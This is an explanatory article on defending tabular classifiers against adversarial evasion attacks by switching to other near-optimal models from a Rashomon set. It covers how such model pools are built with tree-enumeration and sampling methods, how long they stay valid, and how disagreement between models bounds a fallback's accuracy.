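# Switching to another near-optimal model after an adversarial attack

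## Adversarial examples, near-optimal models and the idea of switching

Reactive robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to recover its accuracy after an attack by switching to a different model, without retraining. The systems are classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a loan application, to one of a few categories, such as "will repay" or "will default". An attacker can often make a classifier err by changing an input very slightly. For many datasets, a practitioner can find many classifiers with almost the same accuracy, and a change that fools one may not fool another. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed switching to one of these other models when an attack succeeds, and coined the term "reactive robustness", in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The paper first circulated in November 2025 and appeared at the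 International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It deals mainly with tabular data, where each row describes a person or a case and each column records one attribute, or feature.

### Adversarial examples

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so little that a person would hardly notice.

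The formal definition needs a classifier f, an input x written as a list of numbers, and the correct label y. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the input. The result is an adversarial example if

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ η.

The second condition sets the attack budget η (eta), the largest change the attacker may make. Without it the definition would be empty, since an attacker could swap one applicant for a completely different one. The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change, and three norms are common:

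- L0 counts how many features the attacker altered, whatever the size of each alteration.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

Suppose a lender rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. An applicant who would default has an income of 0.45, a debt ratio of 0.55 and a credit history length of 0.30, and uses 0.70 of the available card limit. Model A approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt ratio, so it correctly predicts a default. The applicant now overstates income as 0.51 and understates the debt ratio as 0.49, and model A approves the loan. Two features changed, so the L0 size of the attack is 2. Its L2 size is about 0.085 and its L∞ size is 0.06.

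Real credit models are less crude, but the attack works on them too. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used nearly 400,000 loans from the American platform Lending Club. The attacker could change only what an applicant could plausibly misreport, such as income, debt ratio, card balance and the purpose of the loan, and could shift each feature by at most a tenth of its range (an L∞ budget of 0.1). Their logistic regression (a standard linear model) flagged about 17,200 of some 62,600 applicants as likely defaulters on unaltered data, and about 15,900 under attack. The effect is moderate largely because the attacker was restricted to alterable features.

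Norms suit tables less well than images. A tiny change to every pixel leaves a cat looking like a cat, whereas a change of L0 size 1 can turn "employed" into "unemployed". Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, point out that a lender who rejects the altered application is right, because the applicant is a worse risk. The definition above assumes that the correct answer stays the same for every change within the budget. Hsu and colleagues explicitly accept this assumption. Since nobody knows the true label of an altered row, they score a model against the original row's label.

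The danger of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims make up the threat model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Many real attackers are somewhere in between. For example, they may know the type of model but not its parameters.

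A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it with full knowledge of it, and submit them to the real target. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that an example made against one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small classifiers of handwritten digits and found that it varied widely. Examples built against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples built against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. The rate reached 87.1% between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted examples built against other types of model fairly well, while logistic regression,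 decision trees and even ensembles were considerably more vulnerable.

Transfer is the central problem for a defender who plans to switch models. A replacement helps only to the extent that the attacker's examples fail against it, and the 2016 result means that choosing a different type of model does not guarantee that they will fail.

### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

The other half of the idea comes from statistics. In a paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, Breiman (2001) observed that many different models often have about the same error on a dataset. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

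Breiman's simplest illustration is a regression that may use any five of 30 available variables, which gives about 140,000 possible choices. Analysts normally keep the equation with the lowest error, but usually many others have an error within 1% of the lowest, and they may use quite different variables. Breiman saw the same thing in decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality. He quoted an earlier remark to similar effect from a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder.

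Breiman was concerned that if equally good models disagree about which variables matter, an analyst cannot learn how nature works from any one of them. The same disagreement is useful to a defender, because changing a variable may mislead one model but not another. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model to predict loan defaults on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and six of the seven models were within two percentage points of each other. They then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the loss of an additive risk model. The additive model depended most on the number of recent credit inquiries, while boosted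 trees depended most on an external risk score. An applicant who understated card debt would probably shift the logistic regression's prediction but have little effect on the additive model's.

It is not fully settled why so many datasets behave like this, but Rudin (2025) gives noise as a cause in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan. This randomness makes it easy to overfit, which pushes practitioners towards simpler classes of model, where a larger fraction of the models look about equally good. Rudin expects the effect to be weaker in image recognition, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. If that is right, lending, medicine and criminal justice offer more near-optimal models to switch to than the image tasks on which researchers first studied adversarial examples.

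The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees, and let obj(f) be the quantity that training tries to minimise: the average loss on the training data (for instance, the share of errors) plus, usually, a penalty for complexity. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest value. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε },

that is, every model in the class whose objective lies within a tolerance ε (epsilon) of the best. Its members are the near-optimal models. Hsu and colleagues describe ε as typically a slight drop in accuracy, of 1–3%.

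Papers apply the tolerance ε differently, which matters when comparing them. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the best objective by (1 + ε), while Hsu and colleagues add ε to it. If the best objective is 0.30 and ε = 0.02, the additive rule admits models with objectives up to 0.32, but the multiplicative rule admits only those up to 0.306.

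A large Rashomon set does not guarantee useful variety. The relevant measure for a defender is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict different labels. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues found that the size of the set is a poor guide to disagreement. They trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets whose members disagreed more, while varying the order of the training data tended to produce larger sets whose members mostly agreed.

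### The defence as a sequence

The lender in the example might also have a model B, which approves anyone whose credit-history figure exceeds the share of the card limit in use and has been as accurate as model A on past loans. The dishonest applicant has a credit-history figure of 0.30 and is using 0.70 of the card limit. The false statements about income and debt change neither number, so model B predicts a default both before and after the attack. If the lender learns that applicants are gaming model A, it can switch to model B the same day.

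Written out in general form, the procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a pool. The practitioner stores a number of near-optimal models, chosen so that they differ in their predictions.
2. Deploy one of them. It alone answers queries.
3. Detect an attack. The sign may be a fall in accuracy on recent cases, odd user behaviour, an audit, or a complaint from someone who knows the field.
4. Select a fallback model from the pool, one that behaves differently from the attacked model.
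5. Switch. The fallback takes over, and no training takes place.

The first step may take less work than it seems. Hsu and colleagues observe that ordinary development already generates many near-optimal models, through different random seeds, settings and fairness constraints, and that institutions could keep these instead of only one, as they do now. Most of the practical difficulty is in the third and fourth steps. The defender does not need to work out how the attack was made, but must notice it and have a stored model that makes errors on different inputs.

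Model B can also be fooled, for example by an applicant with a credit history of 0.50 and card use of 0.55 who declares card use of 0.49. Switching changes which inputs can fool the model in use, so the attacker has to start again, but it does not make any single model harder to fool.

Hsu and colleagues use the term "reactive robustness" in two ways. In their introduction, it means the ability to switch to a near-optimal model that behaves differently. Later they apply it to a "rotating model scheme", which covers both switching after a detected attack and rotating predictions among several models in advance, so that no single adversarial example works against all of them. The word "reactive" suits only switching after an attack, because rotation in advance happens whether or not an attack has been detected. Rotation also has an older name in computer security, moving target defence, which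 means any scheme that keeps changing the model that answers queries.

### What switching is not

Many organisations already respond to problems by retraining their models, which Hsu and colleagues describe as slow and computationally intensive. Switching is faster when an attack happens because the organisation has already computed the alternative models. It does not always reduce the total work, because computing a whole Rashomon set takes far more effort than finding one good model, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge.

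Voting is more similar to switching. An ensemble runs several models on every input and combines their answers, so an attacker must fool enough of them at once to change the result. This defense works from the first query and needs no detector. In a switching scheme, one model makes the decisions and the others stay unused until the defender needs them. The same diverse models could serve either purpose, and Hsu and colleagues treat the two as complementary.

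A third option is to harden one model before release, mainly through adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Hardening is meant to prevent even the first attack from succeeding, whereas switching after detection lets some attacks succeed and does not reverse loans granted before anyone noticed the problem.

The attacks discussed here alter inputs at prediction time, which NIST calls evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment. The models in a pool normally learn from the same data, so poisoned rows can affect all of them and may leave the defender with no clean model to switch to.

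A few poisoned rows can lower overall accuracy only by a limited amount. Hsu and colleagues prove that if two datasets of n rows differ in at most K of them, and loss is the share of misclassified rows, then any model in the Rashomon set of one dataset at tolerance ε is in the Rashomon set of the other at tolerance ε + 2K/n. With 100 poisoned rows in 10,000, a model whose loss is within 0.02 of the best on the poisoned data is within 0.04 of the best on the clean data. But this result limits only the average loss, and a backdoor attack can succeed without raising it much. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs that the model should get wrong. A model can learn that pattern and remain as accurate on ordinary inputs, and so can every fallback model trained on the same rows.

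## How a pool of accurate, different models is built and kept valid

The method for filling the pool depends on the type of model. For small decision trees, software can now list all or almost all near-optimal models. For neural networks and most other types, no complete list is possible, so the practitioner has to collect a sample of near-optimal models and check that they differ.

### Listing every near-optimal decision tree

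Even small trees are too numerous to test one by one. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, according to Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. Only a minute share of them are near-optimal. TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, rules out the rest in bulk. It accepts only yes-or-no features, so a practitioner must first turn a number such as income into questions such as "is income above 40,000?". Its objective is the share of misclassified training rows plus a penalty λ (lambda) for every leaf, the end point where a tree gives its answer. The algorithm has four steps:

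1. Find the best tree with an existing solver and multiply its objective by (1 + ε). The result is the threshold for the Rashomon set.
2. Grow partial trees and compute a lower bound for each, the smallest objective that any way of finishing it could reach. The bound includes the errors in finished leaves and the penalty for all leaves so far. In the unfinished parts it counts only unavoidable errors, which occur when rows have identical features but different labels.
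3. Discard every partial tree whose bound exceeds the threshold, along with all its extensions.
4. Assemble complete trees from the pieces that remain.

Suppose the best objective is 0.30, ε is 0.02 and λ is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.306. A partial tree has three leaves, and the finished ones already misclassify 28% of all rows. Its bound is at least 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, so it can't be extended into a near-optimal tree.

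TreeFARMS keeps the work manageable with dynamic programming, solving each smaller problem once and reusing the answer. It can reuse answers because different sequences of questions often lead to the same subset of rows, and the good subtrees for that subset do not depend on the earlier questions. To build all trees that start with a given question, TreeFARMS pairs each stored left subtree with each stored right subtree and keeps the pairs whose objectives add up to no more than the threshold. It also stores subtrees with equal objectives as a group. This saves a great deal of memory because there can be vastly more trees than distinct objective values, which are only about as numerous as the training rows. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which criminal defendants will be rearrested, Xin and colleagues found 10¹² trees within 15% of the best objective with λ set to 0.005.

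TreeFARMS requires the user to guess a suitable tolerance ε in advance, and the memory it needs grows quickly with the number of features and the depth of the trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, which produces trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the best 1,000, for example, instead of choosing ε.

SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question and combines them only as needed. If the two best left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination has an objective of 0.20. The next candidates have objectives of 0.42 and 0.50, so SORTD returns the one at 0.42 and stores the other for later. For the bottom two levels of a tree, it counts how often pairs of features occur together instead of repeatedly splitting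 the data. In tests on 30 datasets, SORTD listed whole sets of up to a million trees as much as 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, usually with less than 1 GB of memory.

PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, gives up guaranteed completeness for speed. For each possible question, a fast heuristic finishes the tree on both sides, and PRAXIS drops the question if the two sides' combined objective value exceeds the threshold. This can wrongly exclude qualifying trees, because the heuristic may miss a better way to finish. To recover some of them, PRAXIS raises the limit on the left subtree's objective value whenever it finds a better right subtree than the heuristic did, then searches the left again. Every tree it returns meets the threshold, so its only possible error is to omit trees that qualify.

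Heile and colleagues ran all three algorithms with λ at 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and at most five questions in a row. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB.

| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 0.1 s, 0.1 GB |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 s, 2.9 GB | 365 s, 3.3 GB | 1 s, 0.9 GB |
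| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28.3 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 1 s, 0.3 GB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 h, 14.3 GB | 26 s, 0.2 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h, 22.0 GB | 35 s, 0.3 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 min, 21.5 GB |

SORTD's speed advantage over TreeFARMS reversed on Taxi and Diabetes, which have many rows and few features. PRAXIS was fastest on every dataset and missed few near-optimal trees. At this setting, it found all of them on 20 of the 22 datasets where an exact algorithm could supply the full set for comparison. With a smaller leaf penalty, its worst average recovery was 98.4%. The missing trees may be unusual ones, which a defender would particularly want, but so few are missing that this is unlikely to matter much. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to building a pool of shallow trees for tables with up to a few hundred yes-or-no features.

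### Sampling from other classes of model

Few other model classes have methods this thorough. By early 2025, researchers had methods for generalised additive models, which add up a separate score for each feature, and for risk scores, which add up whole-number points. Like the tree algorithms, these methods sorted tabular data into two categories, according to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), which extended the approach to a type of image classifier.

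Some linear models are easier still, because their Rashomon set has a known shape. In ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the near-optimal weight vectors w fill an ellipsoid around the best vector w*:

(w − w*)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI) (w − w*) ≤ ε,

where X is the table of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is now the strength of the penalty on weights. If two features carry almost the same information, the ellipsoid is long in the direction that moves weight from one to the other. A practitioner can move along it and obtain a model that relies on a different feature at almost no cost in accuracy.

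Neural networks have no such convenient description. The simplest approach is to train many networks from different random starting points and keep those within the tolerance, which takes a full training run for each candidate. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2022, starts from one trained network. It adjusts the network's weights to push the prediction for a chosen input towards each class in turn, while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. This method searches directly for models that disagree, but it must repeat the optimisation for many inputs and classes.

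Hsu and colleagues used adversarial weight perturbation to build pools of small networks, with much looser tolerances than the 1–3% drop in accuracy they describe as typical. They accepted networks with a loss up to 80% above the best on two small datasets, and up to 50% above on COMPAS. These percentages refer to cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident a prediction is, so they do not translate directly into lost accuracy. A practitioner should still check each network's accuracy before calling it a fallback.

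Dropout sampling needs no further training. It switches off a random selection of a trained network's weights or units, and each selection gives a slightly different model. The practitioner keeps the models whose loss stays within the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reported that this was between 20 and 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining. The paper also works out how much dropout a tolerance allows. In ridge regression, if each weight has a probability p of removal, the expected rise in squared error is

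p(1 − p) w*ᵀ diag(XᵀX) w*,

compared with a model that shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − p. The notation diag(XᵀX) means the matrix XᵀX with everything off its diagonal set to zero. Raising p from 1% to 10% makes the expected rise about nine times as large. A tight tolerance therefore permits only light dropout, which probably leaves the models close to the original.

Many practitioners prefer gradient boosting for tabular data. It adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. *RashomonGB* (Hsiang Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique for sampling near-optimal models of this type. On more than 20 datasets, it was better than existing methods at revealing how much near-optimal models disagree and at finding accurate models that also met fairness constraints. Nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting models make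 good fallbacks.

### What ordinary retraining misses

The easiest pool to assemble consists of the models left over from development, which differ in their random seeds and settings. Experiments by Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggest that such models are often too alike. Every experiment varied the depth, splitting rule and random seed of the decision trees, but the experiments differed in how much the training data varied.

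The first experiment used an artificial dataset in which two classes overlapped completely in one region. Half of the test points lay there, and their labels were effectively random, so a varied set of accurate models should have split evenly on them. But 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 rows behaved similarly even in that region. Bootstrapping, which means training each model on rows drawn at random with replacement, worked much better. With just 200 trees, each trained on 800 drawn rows, it came close to showing the true amount of disagreement.

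Frohnapfel and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted employment from American survey data, with 253 trees per method. They found the fewest people with conflicting predictions when they trained every tree on identical data. Bootstrapping and adding a little noise to the features each did about as well as drawing a fresh sample for every tree, while leaving out one of the 13 features at random did worse. But they accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy, so the benefit of bootstrapping may be smaller in a pool with a tolerance of 1–3%.

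On the Monk2 dataset, Xin and colleagues trained on many subsets of the data and got roughly 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were not near-optimal, while TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. This result is less favourable to bootstrapping than that of Frohnapfel and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Xin and colleagues counted trees, many of which may make nearly the same predictions, while Frohnapfel and colleagues measured how widely the predictions varied. A defender who needs ten dissimilar fallbacks does not need to find all 100 million trees. If no exact algorithm exists for the class of model in use, bootstrapping and then discarding the inaccurate models is a reasonable way to build a pool.

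Some gaps in the pool remain no matter how the practitioner samples models. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that near-optimal models for allocating scarce healthcare did not reflect the full range of equally useful allocations. They attributed this partly to the sampling methods and partly to structural biases that make all the equally good models rate some qualified people as risky. Switching to another near-optimal model cannot correct an error that all of them make.

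### Training networks to differ

Instead of hoping that separately trained networks will differ, a practitioner can reward them for it during training. Four well-known methods of this kind come from research on ensembles:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting, 2019) rewards networks for spreading the probability they give to wrong classes in different ways, while leaving them free to agree on the correct class. It needs only the networks' outputs, so it adds little computation.
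- GAL (gradient alignment loss, 2019) penalises networks whose gradients point in similar directions. A gradient shows which small change to an input raises the loss fastest, so networks with similar gradients tend to fail under the same change. Computing the penalty requires a second round of differentiation, which slows training.
- DVERGE (2020) constructs inputs that exploit the fragile features one network relies on, and trains the other networks to classify those inputs correctly. The cost is a repeated search for such inputs throughout training.
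- TRS (transferability reduced smooth, 2021) penalises similar gradients and also large ones, since an attack can still transfer between networks that react sharply to small changes. It too needs a search inside the training loop.

All four methods train the networks together, so they cannot improve a pool of models that already exists. They also build ensembles, where a weak member does little harm if the vote is correct, whereas a fallback model has to be accurate by itself.

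A more recent method builds this requirement into the training objective. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with image classifiers that first predict concepts a person would understand, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then predict the class from those concepts. Hsu and colleagues call the resulting models RashomonCBMs. They minimise

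max L_class + λ · max L_concept − α · (average diversity).

Each maximum is over the models in the pool, so training concentrates on whichever model is currently worst and no member falls far behind. L_class is the loss for predicting the class, and L_concept is the loss for predicting the concepts. λ sets the weight of the concept loss, and α sets the weight of diversity. A model's diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its predicted concepts and those of the other models. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

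Training ten large networks at once would normally need about ten times the memory for intermediate results. Feng and colleagues avoid this by having all the models share one fixed, pretrained backbone, the large part of the network that extracts features from an image. Each model has its own adapters, small additions that modify the backbone's calculations. Model m replaces a backbone matrix W with W + UₘVₘ, where Uₘ and Vₘ are narrow matrices. For a W of 400 × 400, adapters of rank 4 contain 3,200 numbers, compared with 160,000 in W. Training also holds the intermediate results of only one model in memory at a time, so peak memory is close to that of training a single model.

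Across five image datasets, Feng and colleagues produced more diverse models than their baselines did, using much less memory. When Hsu and colleagues reused ten of these models to recognise animals in photographs, clean accuracy averaged 97.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The shared backbone limits how much the models can differ. If it misses some detail of an image, no adapter is likely to recover it fully, so all ten models may share the weakness.

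### Choosing a small pool from a large set

Tree algorithms create the opposite problem, since they return far more models than anyone can test and document. For six tabular datasets, Hsu and colleagues chose tolerances between 0.01 and 0.04 and obtained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees per dataset. They used three rules for choosing a few of them. Each begins with the best tree and compares trees by their disagreement:

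- Closest: keep adding the tree that disagrees least with the best tree.
- Farthest: keep adding the tree with the highest average disagreement with those already chosen.
- Evenly spaced: sort all trees by their disagreement with the best tree and take them at regular intervals, such as every tenth tree out of 1,000.

Suppose tree A is the best, and trees B, C, D and E disagree with it on 1%, 6%, 8% and 10% of rows. For a pool of three, the closest rule selects A, B and C, and the evenly spaced rule selects A, C and E. The farthest rule selects A and E first, then adds the tree with the highest average disagreement with those two. If E disagrees with B on 9% of rows, with C on 4% and with D on 12%, the averages for B, C and D are 5%, 5% and 10%, so the rule adds D. A weakness of even spacing is that it considers only the distance from A, so it selects both C and E although they disagree on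 only 4% of rows.

The closest rule is mainly useful as a comparison, because a fallback that nearly copies the attacked model will probably make the same mistakes. Choosing between the other two is harder. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the farthest rule concentrates on particular regions of the Rashomon set, while even spacing represents the whole set better. However, they designed these rules to study how much the chosen trees reveal about the training data, not to find the best pool for switching, and the amount revealed also depends on the rule. A defender who expects attacks on particular features could reasonably add a requirement, such as having at least one fallback that does not use income.

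### How long a pool stays valid

A pool may sit unused for months before an attack while the population changes. Hsu and colleagues prove two results about whether the pool's models remain near-optimal.

Their Theorem 5.4 covers a change in the mix of inputs, from a distribution D to a distribution D′, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A lender might receive more applications from young people, for instance, although young people with a given record repay as often as before. The theorem measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For a loss between 0 and 1, it states that if

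KL(D ‖ D′) ≤ ε²/8,

then every model within ε/2 of the best on D is within ε of the best on D′. With ε = 0.02, the permitted divergence is 0.0004/8 = 0.00005, and the guarantee covers only models that were within 0.01 of the best beforehand.

The proof uses a standard inequality, which implies that if the divergence is 0.00005, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.005 between the two distributions. Any model's average loss can therefore change by at most 0.005. In the worst case, the fallback's loss rises by 0.005 and the new best model's loss falls by 0.005, so a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.02.

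This allowance is tiny. If young people make up half of all applicants, an increase to about 50.5% uses it up. An increase to 55% would require ε to be about 0.2, and a guarantee that a fallback is within 20 percentage points of the best model is of little use. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a pool may well remain valid under much larger changes.

Theorem 5.5, the earlier result on poisoned rows, also applies to ordinary changes in the data. If K of the n rows change, the tolerance grows by 2K/n, so changing 1% of the rows adds 0.02. The factor of 2 arises because the changed rows can raise the fallback's share of errors by K/n and lower the best model's by the same amount. Unlike Theorem 5.4, this result allows labels to change as well as inputs.

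Xin and colleagues proved that if a practitioner removes K of the n rows, the best tree for the remaining data is already in the original Rashomon set, provided that the set's multiplicative tolerance was at least 2K/n divided by the best objective. With a best objective of 0.30 and 1% of rows removed, a tolerance of about 6.7% is enough. A practitioner who expects the data to change can therefore store a wider set than they need now and search it again later instead of computing a new one.

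Hsu and colleagues also tested stability experimentally. They computed the Rashomon sets of four datasets with ε = 0.03, then altered between 0.25% and 6% of the rows. To make the change systematic, they divided each dataset into five clusters of similar rows, deleted rows from one cluster, and duplicated the same number from another, flipping each duplicate's label with 50% probability. They averaged the results over five altered versions of each dataset.

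With the tolerance widened by 2K/n, every original tree stayed in the set. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the calculations were right. The widened tolerance is also a weak standard for large changes. For a 6% change, it is 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15. A more informative test kept the tolerance at 0.03, and some trees dropped out, with more doing so as the changes grew. The paper's main text reports that over 80% of the trees remained after a 6% change and links this figure to the widened tolerance, but no tree dropped out under that tolerance, so the figure most likely belongs to the fixed one. If so, the result is encouraging, because most of the pool stayed within the original tolerance after a fairly large change.

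Both theorems compare a model with the best one available after the change, and neither guarantees a particular accuracy. If the best model's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% because the task has become harder, a fallback at 59% still counts as near-optimal. A practitioner should therefore score the stored models regularly on recent cases with known outcomes. This identifies fallbacks that have become too inaccurate to use, and it takes little computation because it involves no training.

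Neither theorem covers an attack that alters most inputs. If an attacker changes half of the rows, Theorem 5.5 adds 1 to the tolerance, which makes its guarantee useless because a share of errors can never exceed 1. Theorem 5.4 does not apply because the altered inputs keep their original labels, which changes the relation between inputs and labels. Under such an attack, a fallback's accuracy depends on whether its predictions on the altered inputs differ from the attacked model's.

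## When an attack on one model leaves another accurate

Whether a fallback model resists an attack on the deployed model depends on how the two models differ. A fallback is needed because a short, simple model is usually easy to fool on its own.

### Why one short rule list is fragile

Hsu and colleagues prove this for rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. The first rule that applies to an input decides the prediction. A lender might use this one:

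1. If the applicant has missed a payment, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a permanent job, predict repayment.
3. Otherwise, predict default.

Their Theorem 4.2 concerns data with yes-or-no features and the labels 0 (here, default) and 1 (repayment). It assumes that the first rule predicts 0, that each rule predicts the majority label among the rows it catches, and that each condition combines at most l features. Let I be the position of the first rule that predicts 1, and suppose that at least one possible input reaches it. Of the n rows, n₊ have label 1, and the rules before rule I catch n̄₊ of these. An attacker who may flip up to l + I − 1 features in each row can then raise the share of errors by at least

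(n₊ − n̄₊)/n.

If every condition uses a single feature, one flip per row is enough.

The attacker can make the list misclassify every row that reaches rule I. If the row's label is 1, the attacker flips up to l features so that rule 1 applies and predicts 0. If its label is 0, the attacker flips up to l features to satisfy rule I, and at most one more for each of the I − 1 earlier rules so that none of them applies first. Errors therefore rise by the number of these rows that the list had classified correctly. Each rule predicts the majority label among the rows it applies to, so the number it classifies correctly is at least the number with label 1. Rule I and the later rules apply to n₊ − n̄₊ rows with label 1, so errors rise by at least that many.

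Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants and one flip for each:

| Rule | Will repay | Will default | Errors before attack | Errors after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| 3 | 50 | 300 | 50 | 350 |

The error rate rises from 0.15 to 0.85. The theorem guarantees a rise of at least (500 − 50)/1,000 = 0.45. The paper's main text has n where the appendix has n₊, but the appendix must be right, since using n would put the error rate in this example above 100%.

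The theorem counts both rejected good applicants and approved defaulters as errors. Of the 700 new errors, 400 are good applicants who falsely report a missed payment, which no one seeking a loan would do. If only future defaulters cheat, the 300 caught by rule 3 can still get a loan by claiming a permanent job.

Hsu and colleagues also attacked near-optimal decision trees one at a time on three datasets, again with one flip per row. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. A replacement tree from the same set is therefore probably just as fragile when someone attacks it directly.

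### Disagreement on the attacked inputs

Let f̂ be the deployed model, f the fallback, and S′ a copy of the dataset S in which an attacker has altered the rows to fool f̂. Write L_S′(f) for the share of S′ that f misclassifies, and H_S′(f, f̂) for the disagreement of the two models on S′. Whenever f is wrong about an input, either f̂ is wrong too or the models disagree. Hence

L_S′(f) ≤ L_S′(f̂) + H_S′(f, f̂).

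The same argument works with the models swapped, and the two inequalities together give

|L_S′(f) − L_S′(f̂)| ≤ H_S′(f, f̂).

Suppose the attack raises the deployed model's error to 0.80. A fallback that disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs has an error of at least 0.70. For an error of 0.30, the defender needs a fallback that disagrees with the deployed model on at least 50% of those inputs. These limits hold for every type of model and any number of classes.

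Disagreement is necessary for recovery but not sufficient, because the fallback may disagree on inputs that the deployed model still classifies correctly. If the deployed model is right on 20% of the inputs and the fallback disagrees with it on exactly those, the fallback is wrong on every input.

Hsu and colleagues stop at the inequality, but with two classes a little algebra gives an exact result. If the deployed model is wrong and the fallback disagrees, the fallback must be right, because only one other label exists. So

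L_S′(f) = L_S′(f̂) − D_wrong + D_right,

where D_wrong is the share of attacked inputs on which the models disagree and the deployed model is wrong, and D_right is the share on which they disagree and it is right. With invented figures, if the deployed model's error is 0.80, D_wrong is 0.55 and D_right is 0.05, the fallback's error is

0.80 − 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.30.

The models disagree on 60% of the inputs here, but the fallback could be much less accurate with the same amount of disagreement. If the deployed model were wrong on two-thirds of those inputs (40% of all inputs) and right on the rest (20% of all inputs), the fallback's error would be 60%. That is the worst case, since the deployed model is right on only 20% of all inputs. In general, a fallback is certain to do better than the deployed model if their disagreement is more than twice the deployed model's adversarial accuracy. If the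 attack succeeds on every input, D_right is zero and the fallback's adversarial accuracy equals the disagreement.

The exact formula fails with three or more classes, because both models can be wrong in different ways. If the deployed model mistakes an altered picture of a cat for a dog and the fallback mistakes it for a fox, they disagree but the defender gains nothing. The fallback's error is then the deployed model's error, minus the disagreements in which the fallback is right, plus those in which the deployed model is right. In the example, the models disagree on 0.55 of the inputs. If the fallback is right on 0.30 and the deployed model on 0.05, the fallback's error is 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.55.

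*TRS* (2021), which introduced the training method of that name, adds a stricter definition of transfer for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Under this definition, an adversarial example transfers only if both models predict that label. If the attacker wants a cat classified as a dog, the attack doesn't transfer to a fallback model that predicts "fox", even though that answer is also wrong.

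### Why clean disagreement is only a proxy

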